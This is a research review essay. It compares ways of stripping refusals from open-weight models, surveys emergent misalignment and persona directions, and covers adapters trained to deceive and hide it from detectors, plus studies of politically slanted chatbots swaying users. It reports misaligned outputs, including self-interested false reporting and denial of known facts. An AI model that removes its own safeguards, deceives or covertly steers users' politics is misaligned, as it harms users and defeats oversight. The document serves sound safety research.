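Someone who has a model's weights can either train its refusals away or edit them out. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, which John Halloran of the defence contractor Leidos published in April 2026, compares the two methods on the same six models, which have 4 to 14 billion weights. Three are ordinary instruction-following models and three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The training method used a LoRA trained on 5,000 examples, only 100 of which were harmful.

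| Measure | Trained adapter | Direct weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Models on which it reduced refusals more | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| General ability, average change | down 13.4% | down 2.2% |
| False answers to trick questions (TruthfulQA) | up 8.9 points | up 3.6 points |
| Summaries with factual errors (TofuEval) | up 41.2 points | down 1.7 points |

Neither method was better overall at removing refusals, and results varied widely between models. The edit lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 98% to 10%, while the adapter lowered it to 25%. On a small Qwen reasoning model, the edit lowered the rate only from 81% to 71%, while the adapter lowered it to 35%. Neither method came close to the near-total removal that Lermen and colleagues reported, although the models, requests and judge were all different.

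The methods differed much more in how well the model worked afterward. With the adapter attached, 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries contained factual errors, up from 55%, and its score for following instructions dropped from 80% to 31%. The edited version made fewer errors than the original and followed instructions equally well. The model with the adapter would comply with a criminal's requests, but its help would be unreliable.

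Halloran also had the altered models write jailbreaks against two other models. The edited versions succeeded more often than their originals in all 12 pairings, while the adapted versions did worse than theirs in 6. The edited models also outperformed the adapted models on requests for help with cyberattacks, but about two thirds of the average difference came from one reasoning model. The two methods' results were much closer on the other five models, and nearly identical on some.

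Halloran concludes from these results that direct editing is the more dangerous method. That is probably right for these adapters, but the comparison may understate the danger of training in general. The harmless 98% of the training examples came from a set of book passages, which have little to do with following instructions or summarising accurately, and a model trained heavily on such text might lose those skills even without any harmful examples. Lermen and colleagues trained on harmful instructions and responses instead and found no loss on their two tests of general ability, though neither test would have detected a fall in factual accuracy. Yang and colleagues also report that their models stayed helpful. An attacker who chose the data more carefully could perhaps avoid most of the damage, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a safeguard.

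### Exposing a capability and adding one

Removing a model's refusals exposes what it has already learned. The direct edit adds almost no knowledge, since it only cancels one direction in the activations. Training on ten examples cannot teach a model fraud, chemistry and hacking, so if it answers questions on all three afterwards, it must have learned the answers earlier.

The harm from removing refusals therefore depends on what the underlying model can do. On an Anthropic test of taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.2 solved none of 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 4%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release generally because of its hacking ability, solved 6%. Removing refusals from GLM-5.2 would have exposed no ability of this kind, but much the same edit to GLM-5.3 a few months later exposed some.

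How much capability the removal of refusals exposed in GLM-5.3 depends on how success is scored. When Anthropic counted only complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, which makes them look almost equal. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 used the same benchmark but took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. By Vonk's account, GLM-5.3 scored 61% and the best US model 100%. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on cyber tasks overall. That is a short lead, and the developers of those models can still withdraw access to them.

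An attacker with more money might try to add a dangerous ability that the model lacks. Lermen and colleagues had urged developers to test what fine-tuning could do before releasing weights, and in 2025 OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This was a far heavier intervention than any above, and it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. For biology, OpenAI built tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it had the model work as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

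Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

Heavy training by one of the world's best-equipped laboratories did not bring gpt-oss up to the level of an existing closed model, whereas a few dollars are enough to remove the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model. The model's ability was the main limit on an attacker who had gpt-oss, and refusals were a minor obstacle.

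This finding has two limitations. First, OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, and its "worst case" was only the worst that one team achieved with 2025 methods. Second, the finding is dated. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out well after o3, so an attacker today starts from a much stronger open model and has less capability to add.

### Compliance, harm and values

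Refusal benchmarks are a poor guide to harm. In Halloran's results, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. On a second benchmark, made up of requests for help with cyberattacks, an automated judge ruled that the same model gave useful assistance 98% of the time. Editing out the model's refusals raised that figure by half a percentage point. Either the model's safety training had never covered such requests or the judge was too generous. In both cases, a study would have reported a large loss of safety if it had used only the first benchmark, and almost none if it had used only the second.

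A model's help on a test also does not lead directly to damage in the world. An attacker still needs a target, some skill, and hardware to run the model, and GLM-5.3 requires data-centre machines. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI analyst Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights became available, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a month is a short time, victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and attackers have good reason to keep quiet about it.

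These results also do not show that the altered models had acquired bad values. In one sample reply published by Lermen and colleagues, the altered model advised a user on how to manipulate a partner into staying, but began by calling manipulation "a complex and often unethical practice". It still expressed a moral opinion even though it no longer refused. In another sample, the model wrote a newspaper article playing down the dangers of smoking because the user had asked for one. Neither reply is evidence that the model would manipulate or mislead a user who had not asked for anything similar.

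These are only samples, though, and they don't show that the model's character was unchanged. The rise in false answers on TruthfulQA doesn't show that it changed, either, since a damaged model makes more mistakes even without any inclination to deceive. To find out whether training on harmful examples also changes a model's character, researchers need to ask it ordinary questions and see whether it volunteers something harmful.

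## Experiments on adapters that make models broadly malicious or deceptive

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, many of its answers to ordinary questions were malicious. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The work started a line of research that gives the most direct evidence on whether a small module can change a model's values as well as its willingness to comply.

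Each training example paired a coding request with code that contained a security hole, without mentioning the hole or any wish to do harm. The test was eight open-ended questions, none about code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that, among other answers, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. A control set pairs the same coding requests with safe code, so any difference between the two resulting models must come from the security holes and not from training on code.

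A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold is intended to exclude gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which reused the data, reports that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned by this measure. Betley and colleagues also trained a LoRA on an open model, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code, and 4.7% of its answers were misaligned.

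### Smaller adapters and a common direction

Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with harmful advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. This produced the effect in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and even with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to its layer's output. Changing the activations along one direction can therefore change a model's character across many unrelated subjects.

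Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted such a direction from a rank-1 adapter on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They added it to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the bad data, to make it misbehave. They also removed the direction from the model with that adapter and from two others fine-tuned from the same original. Wang and colleagues (2025) had found a similar "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that existed before the bad training. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

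Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such directions for malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and inventing facts. Their persona vectors are ordinary contrastive steering vectors, so making one doesn't require training a model to behave badly. They used the vectors mainly for defence, for example to identify training data that would push a model towards a trait. They also added the vector to the activations during training on bad data. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights had to change less to fit the data.

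The most direct replication with adapters is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026). They trained LoRAs for four open models of 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. With adapters trained on good answers from the same fields, at most 0.42% of answers (one in 240) were misaligned.

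Vetter and colleagues then asked whether ordinary human writing could do the same. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misbehaviour, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Training on lightly cleaned versions of the human text worked poorly. The highest rate was 4.6%, and at that setting 32% of the answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a model wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. Questions and answers written from random documents yielded 4.0% in the same model, so both the content and the format contributed.

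This is mildly reassuring about accidents, since a company that fine-tunes on its own archive of human-written text is unlikely to get a model that is both malicious and coherent. It offers no protection against someone who deliberately trains a malicious model, because any chatbot can write the training examples.

### The same data, with and without an adapter

Researchers had shown that adapters could produce emergent misalignment, but not whether using an adapter rather than retraining the whole model affected the result. Drake and Eberstadt, both at Oxford, tested this in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the model on Betley's insecure code in two ways, by training a LoRA with the model frozen and by retraining every weight. Both methods used the same examples, format, starting weights and number of steps. Over four runs of each, the chat version of the model gave 109 misaligned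 answers out of 3,200 (3.4%) with the adapter and 11 (0.3%) after full retraining. With an adapter trained on the secure code, about 0.1% of answers were misaligned.

| Training data | Adapter | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Sound medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Each medical figure comes from a single run. In those runs, openly harmful advice corrupted the model with both an adapter and full retraining, so full retraining does not protect against all harmful training data. The choice of method mattered only for the code, where the harm was hidden.

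The code result has held up against several checks. Learning rate and hardware differed between the two methods, but when Drake and Eberstadt ran both on the same setup, the rates were 3.5% and 0.1%. Fully retrained models also tended to answer everything in code, which could have hidden their bad opinions. Prompting the coding version of the model to reason first raised the share of prose answers to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. The adapter result was less consistent, since in one of their five runs the adapter's rate was no higher than its control's.

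Loss of safety training doesn't explain the difference, because all four chat versions (adapter or full retraining, insecure or secure code) had drifted back towards the untuned base model by about the same proportion. Secure code even moved the model further along the refusal direction than insecure code did, yet only the adapter trained on insecure code gave malicious answers at a rate clearly above its control. The experiment therefore separated refusal removal from value steering. Lowet and Kurzeja's value-free control adapters also loosened refusals without making the model's character worse.

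### Why limited capacity might favour a bad character

Drake and Eberstadt propose an explanation based on how much an adapter can learn. To write insecure code well, a model needs many separate behaviors, such as leaving a database query open to tampering in one program and setting file permissions too loosely in another. Full retraining can adjust any weight, so it can build these behaviors without changing the rest of the model. A low-rank adapter can change the model in only a few directions. If the model already has a direction for text that harms its reader, a push along it makes every kind of insecure code a little more likely. This may be the easiest way to reduce the adapter's training error, but it also makes answers on other subjects worse.

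If this is right, smaller adapters should cause more broad misalignment, and they did. At rank 1, 10.4% of answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, while the share of insecure code rose unevenly. Each result comes from a single run, and the larger adapters also fitted the training data better, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of learning together. Fit to the training data can't fully explain the trend, though, because full retraining ended with a higher training error than the adapter and still produced almost no misaligned answers.

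They also measured the supposed shortcut directly by nudging the untrained model's activations along the persona direction and recording how fast its error on the training examples fell. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full retraining, the insecure-code slope shrank to −0.004, as expected if the model no longer needed the shortcut. But the slope was −0.37 on *secure* code, so most of the apparent benefit has nothing to do with security holes, and the direction may partly just help the model write code.

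The explanation for medical advice is different. A harmful answer to a health question already looks much like harmful answers to other questions, so a model that learns to give the first ends up close to giving the second, however much capacity it has. How openly harmful the examples are does not by itself determine how misaligned the model becomes. Drake and Eberstadt had the training sets rated for explicit harm, and extreme-sports advice scored highest, but under full retraining it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, against 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice. Ranking all four datasets, including code, by how important the persona direction was to each retrained model's training error did give the right order, though with four items that would happen by chance once in 24 tries.

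All of these results come from one family of models. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, insecure code had little effect at any rank. A Gemma model with 27 billion weights learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, but its misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o did become malicious after training on the same code, but it may have been trained through an adapter. The capacity account is plausible, and its main prediction, about rank, came out as expected, but nobody has compared the two methods in a second family. If the account holds more widely, adapters are not only the cheaper method but also the riskier one for anyone who fine-tunes on data with hidden flaws.

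### Moving, removing and opposing the direction

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction causes misbehaviour or merely accompanies it. They computed the direction by contrasting a source model's misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source. The effect was real but small. The recipient gave 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for a random vector of the same length. They could not compute a direction from a fourth run because its adapter had produced too few bad answers. The eight test questions were the same ones used to derive the direction, so they repeated the test with twenty new ones. The rates of misaligned answers were then 6.3% with the persona direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% with none.

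Deleting the direction had a larger effect. When it was deleted from the activations of the model fully retrained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. Deleting a random direction changed nothing, and neither did deleting the direction from the insecure-code model. The direction therefore accounts for much of the misbehaviour, but not all of it.

Steering the model away from this direction during training raised the rate instead of protecting the model. With full retraining on bad medical advice, the rate rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion one, with increases in all three runs at each size. Pushing in a random direction left the rate at or below where it started. Drake and Eberstadt think the training process still has to fit the bad answers, so it compensates for the push by moving the weights further the other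 way. Chen and colleagues' defence pushes the model *towards* the trait during training, and the model learns less of it. A push in the same direction can thus have opposite effects on a finished model and on one still in training.

For hidden-flaw data, removing the direction during training did help. Deleting it at every step while training the adapter on insecure code cut misaligned answers from 5.1% to 2.0% of coherent prose, compared with deleting a random direction. A simpler measure, based on earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2025), worked better. Adding a line to the training examples that presented the insecure code as a legitimate exercise the user had asked for reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, and two further runs also gave zero. The model also wrote much less insecure code afterwards, 10% compared with 28%, so part of the improvement may have come from learning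 less from the training examples. This precaution is for honest developers, since an attacker would leave the line out.

### Self-interested excuses for harm

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on explicit moral rules instead of insecure code or quack medicine. They used the fairness and cheating portion of Social Chemistry 101, a public collection of everyday norms drawn from online communities. For each of three open models with 9 to 12 billion weights, they trained one small LoRA on the original norms and another on reversed versions written by a GPT model. The bad lesson came from the reversed norms, not from the public data itself.

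The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision, and asked for a choice and a reason. Two of the researchers sorted the reasons by type without knowing which model had written them. The unmodified Llama model cited rules or professional limits in 40% of its answers and moral principles in another 40%. With the norm-breaking adapter, it appealed to self-interest in 85%. In one case it chose to report falsely that an investigation had found no problems, to protect the company's reputation. Pixtral appealed to self-interest about 65% of the time, with many incoherent replies, while Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time.

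The 85% represents only 17 of 20 replies, since the researchers coded 180 replies per model across nine conditions. The study is also somewhat inconsistent about what counts as harm. In the design of the dilemmas, keeping a secret is the safe choice because it respects privacy, but in the results concealment is the harmful one. The study does establish that the adapter changed the *kind* of reason the Llama model offered.

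A written prompt had as large an effect as the adapter. Telling the unmodified Llama to be selfish made 85% of its reasons self-interested, and telling the norm-breaking version to be honest made 100% of its reasons moral. Whoever writes the system prompt can therefore override this adapter, at least in short exchanges. The adapter's advantage for an attacker is that it works when the prompt looks harmless.

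### Adapters that make models deceive

Training a model to give wrong answers is easy, but it is not the same as training it to lie. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes pairs of LoRAs for five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One LoRA in each pair is trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, and the paper labels the latter dishonest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that such labels are a problem because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes. The model may therefore give wrong answers by reflex rather than as a strategy to deceive.

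Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a better test, the MASK benchmark, in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. MASK tests a model on a fact under neutral conditions and then again in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as selling a faulty product. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on flawed code, mathematics or medical advice, none of which was about lying. On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 34 after training on flawed mathematics and 57 after training on correct mathematics. Flawed code lowered the score on another part from 71 to 37, but flawed mathematics did not lower it.

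The results are weaker on their second benchmark, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer. The version trained on badly wrong medical advice deceived in 34% of cases, against 22% for the version trained on good advice. The original model deceived in 27% of cases, as did the version trained on severely flawed code. The percentages imply only about 180 test items, so the seven-point rise over the original model could be chance. The MASK results are stronger evidence, though Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that MASK relies on role-play, which makes lying hard to distinguish from following instructions.

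The broadest survey is a November 2026 benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. It covers 104 LoRAs, one for each combination of eight open models and thirteen bad datasets. It scores eight behaviours separately on about 3,200 items, leaves out items on the subject of the training data, and compares each adapted model with its original. Adapters trained on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

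Deception was the behaviour that rose most consistently. It was the largest change for nine of the thirteen datasets and went up in every model, though in the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, by a negligible amount. The size of the rise needs some care. Domingues and colleagues express it as a share of the room left above the original rate:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

The original models already gave deceptive answers on 46% to 70% of these items. Gemma 4 31B's shift of 0.425 would raise a rate of 60% to 77%, which is a large increase but not a change from an honest model to a dishonest one. Because the judge compares answers with a reference, some of the extra "deception" could be errors from lost factual knowledge. Domingues and colleagues measured general ability separately and think lost knowledge does not account for the result, but they can't rule it out.

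Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any behaviour. This may be because of its unusual architecture, in which the LoRA could reach the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. If so, the result reflects a limit of this kind of adapter rather than values that are harder to change. Adapters have taught specific deceptions to Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model in the series.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute made the most convincing examples of trained lying so far. They trained 13 models, each to do something in secret and deny it when asked. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reused seven of these models and identifies those seven as LoRAs. One model assumes that every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms, and its written reasoning gave the user's sex as the explanation. When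 asked whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and then denied knowing. Another model gets mathematics wrong in English but right in Spanish. Others invent academic references or flatter anyone who seems to work at Anthropic.

These models stand out because their written reasoning shows the belief and the contrary statement side by side. Cooney and colleagues found little comparable evidence in seven earlier families of supposedly lying models. Their own models were also hard to detect. Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on the same base models when a prompt told them to lie, but scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed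 the lies. All four methods might have missed a model that had learned to lie without writing down its reasons.

These are deliberate lies, mostly about trivial things, and the researchers specified each one. Emergent misalignment makes models more prone to say false things across many topics, but nobody specified those falsehoods and researchers have seldom verified that they are lies. No experiment has yet shown an adapter that makes a model tell verified lies in pursuit of a harmful aim that the adapter's training data did not contain.

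### How far to trust the rates

Most of these percentages depend on a judge model and a cut-off. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers repeatedly, changing the judge and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. As with attack success rates, figures from studies with different judges are hard to compare, but comparisons within one study are much safer. Drake and Eberstadt checked 200 answers by hand without first seeing their judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 176.

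Incoherent answers distort the rates in a less obvious way. Suppose a damaged model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are gibberish and 14 are malicious. Its malicious rate is 14% of all answers but 20% of coherent ones, and studies differ in which they report. Drake and Eberstadt count all answers. Domingues and colleagues count only coherent ones, and in one of their models the share of coherent answers fell by 26 percentage points after training, so they scored a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set.

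The more serious problem is the choice of control. Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmless but peculiar material, once on unpopular tastes in art and once on toilet humour. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after the art data and 4.5% after the toilet humour. Both figures are higher than the 3.4% from insecure code, although the models and judges were different. Secure code and sound medical advice are good controls for subject matter, but because they are normal text, they can't show how much of the effect comes from malice in the data and how much from its strangeness. Strangeness is unlikely to explain rates of 25% or 35%, but it could explain a rate of 3%.

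A chatbot that gives one malicious answer in thirty would do a lot of damage over a million conversations, but such low rates do matter for judging how robust the original finding is. In Domingues and colleagues' survey, adapters trained on insecure code, as in the original experiment, averaged 0.00 on Betley's own eight questions across the eight open models. A change appeared only on the survey's longer test, mainly in discrimination. Insecure code barely works on these models, but harmful advice still does, so an attacker would use the advice or train directly on openly malicious conversations.

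### Whether there is a persona

The measurements only partly support the idea of a "persona", a single hidden character that bad training activates. The effect is specific to certain directions, since random ones had little or no effect across repeated tests. But when Drake and Eberstadt computed separate directions for code, medical, financial and sports data, the overlap between code and medicine was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the other pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. A persona vector built by Chen and colleagues' method raised misaligned answers to 11.5% in the original chat model, where the insecure-code direction produced none in 800. Yet deleting the same vector from the medical model did not reduce its misbehaviour.

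The behaviour also varies. Vetter and colleagues found that one feature in a Gemma model led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to lectures on how men and women should behave, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. Pairs of Domingues and colleagues' adapters with identical scores on the eight questions usually differed widely on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. These results fit a family of loosely related bad characters better than a single one, so a defence that targets one direction will probably miss some of the others.

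Gupta and colleagues accept that such studies can show what a model does and sometimes why, but they hold that claims about the model's effect on people need separate evidence. None of these experiments measured that effect. Judge models evaluated the malicious answers, and the researchers who read the lies already knew the truth.

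## Experiments on political and extremist steering, in models and in people

Researchers have studied whether a cheap change can give a model a political outlook and whether such a model changes the people who talk to it, but mostly in separate experiments. To study models, they fine-tune one and then rate its answers or give it a questionnaire. To study the effect on people, they mostly use an ordinary chatbot with a hidden instruction.

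### The first partisan and extremist models

The earliest work was on extremism. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on four sets of extremist material and tested whether each version's writing was consistent with its source. A detector identified only a small percentage of the output as machine-written. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) judged GPT-3 significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. They thought OpenAI's controls on its own model were strong and worried more about an unregulated copy. Anyone can now download open-weight models far more capable than GPT-3.

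In February 2023 David Rozado, who had measured a left-leaning slant in ChatGPT, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to lean right. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes him describing his aim of building a model that favoured socially conservative views, low taxes and little regulation. The training set was tiny. *The Crazy Years*, an online discussion that also quotes Rozado, reports that it contained 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests, plus 489 longer answers. A model trained on the answers to a test should do well on that test, so the model's scores on those 11 tests are weak evidence of its outlook on anything else.

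Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, applied the idea to adapters, training LoRAs on a single graphics processor to push two open models of about 7 and 8 billion weights to the left or the right. A larger open model selected partisan social media posts and rewrote them as questions and answers, because training on the raw posts worked poorly. GPT-4 rated the steered models' opinions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). These ratings moved in the intended direction, as did the models' positions on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis and a social one. The evidence is limited, because the ratings rested on five prompts, two of which were identical, and Agiza and colleagues report no test of general ability.

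One study suggests that a cheap adapter can make a small model recognisably left-wing or right-wing, but cannot reliably give it the views of a particular faction. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained LoRAs for five positions in US politics, from progressive left to conservative right, on three open models of 2.7 to 8 billion weights. They used one older graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the progressive-left versions were 7.4 points from the centrist ones. But on the economic axis, the two left-wing positions were only about 1 point apart and the two right-wing ones about 1.9, and neither gap was statistically significant.

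### Spread to topics outside the training data

Training on one political subject changes a model's answers on others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on slanted answers about one topic at a time, after removing questions that touched on the other topics. They scored each reply −1 if it leaned left, 0 if neutral and +1 if it leaned right, then averaged the scores. Some of GPT-3.5's averages shifted by nearly 2, the maximum possible, which means it went from leaning left on almost every question to leaning right on almost every one. Training on right-leaning answers about race also made it lean strongly right on science. A hundred examples were enough to shift a model across topics, and the effect persisted when slanted examples made up only 2% of the training data.

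Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied why training a model on one political topic also shifts its stance on others. They trained a left and a right version of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on each of six topics, and compared how strongly individual neurons fired in the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed whatever the topic, and under 1% differed only for a particular topic. Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected their own topic. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average, so most of the spread must depend on other parts of the model.

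The training answers in those studies avoided party labels but were written to take a political side. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material that a company might plausibly choose for itself. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on 50 to 200 examples each. The examples included dry economics answers with a free-market or left-wing slant, recommendations of country music or of pop and hip-hop, and workplace advice. The political sets named no parties or politicians, and every set passed OpenAI's screening.

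A judge model placed the answers on a left–right scale of length 1. On subjects absent from training, the free-market economics model moved 0.19 to the right on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved 0.17 to the left. Training on 62 practical business and finance questions produced about three quarters of the rightward shift, and training on 50 examples of workplace advice produced 90% of the leftward shift. The economics models' opinions on neutral matters such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. Three other judge models gave almost the same pattern. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, except for a model trained on false claims about food safety, which lost 16 points.

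Some of these models went well beyond a partisan lean and, when asked leading questions, endorsed racist pseudoscience or defended political violence, although neither appeared in the training examples. Graham and colleagues scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1, on 85 prompts that probed hard-right views and 85 that probed hard-left ones.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
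|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Free-market economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-wing economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False food-safety claims | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The free-market model became more extreme on both sets of prompts by about the same amount. Since the score measures extremity and not direction, part of this apparent ideological shift may be a general loss of restraint, which harmless fine-tuning can also cause. The left-wing model's results fit an ideological shift better, because its score rose by 0.26 on the hard-left prompts and only 0.08 on the others. Simple word association also explains some of the models' behavior. When asked which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot, the right-trained models chose right, clockwise or starboard slightly more often than the original model did, and the left-trained models chose them less often.

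GPT-4.1 is a closed model, but Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on an open one, Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, using a LoRA. The rightward shift was 0.04, about a fifth of GPT-4.1's, and the leftward shift was 0.09, about half of GPT-4.1's. One model isn't enough to establish that open models resist this steering better. In GPT-4.1, mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training data halved the leftward shift, which remained significant in all ten categories, while the rightward shift remained significant in only two.

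### Whether a questionnaire measures an outlook

A shift in a model's Political Compass score after partisan training is not by itself evidence that the partisan content caused it. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared fine-tuning on target text with fine-tuning on control text and found that models' scores changed regardless of the content. Mistral, one of the four models tested, moved significantly on both axes after every fine-tuning task, whether it used target or control text.

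Training models on opposite data is a better check, because a general side effect of fine-tuning should not push one model left and the other right. The adapters of Agiza and colleagues pass this check, as do those of Paschalides and colleagues and the economics models of Graham and colleagues. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. On an opinion survey that needs no judge model, the partisan score of Graham and colleagues' models moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

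Using several unrelated measures would help test whether an adapter shifts a model's politics. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used political orientation tests and also measured how closely a model's wording matched that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, which policies it recommended, and how warmly it wrote about politicians. On each measure, most public chatbots leaned left. A researcher could run the same set before and after attaching an adapter.

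### When a plain instruction does as much

Anyone who runs a chatbot can also write "argue as a conservative" in its hidden instructions, which costs nothing. Paschalides and colleagues found that this steers a model much less than training does. On the Political Compass, instructions separated the progressive-left model from the centrist one by 2.4 points, a third of the gap the adapters produced. But the study started from base models, which generally follow instructions badly, so the comparison favours training.

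Steering a chat model takes much less intervention. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) made a liberal and a conservative chatbot from GPT-3.5 by adding an instruction to each message. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass questions, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

Graham and colleagues compared training with prompting more directly by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its prompt. On economics, the examples reproduced most of the shift from training. On other subjects they reproduced much less, and on most of those they reproduced almost none of the free-market model's shift. Training therefore matters most for views that the operator did not specify. It also matters for distribution, because an operator who controls the chatbot can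 rely on a hidden prompt, but someone who wants strangers to download and run a slanted model has to put the slant in the weights or an adapter.

### Partisan chatbots and decisions

Fisher and colleagues tested their chatbots on 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. None of them knew that the chatbot might be biased. Participants first used it to learn about two obscure political topics. They then played a city mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could discuss the plan with the chatbot. They had to send at least three messages and sent five on average.

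People moved towards the chatbot's political side even when they supported the other party. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of shifting further towards support as Democrats who talked to the neutral one. In the budget task, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. On topics that liberals support, the liberal chatbot had no effect beyond that of the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in that direction.

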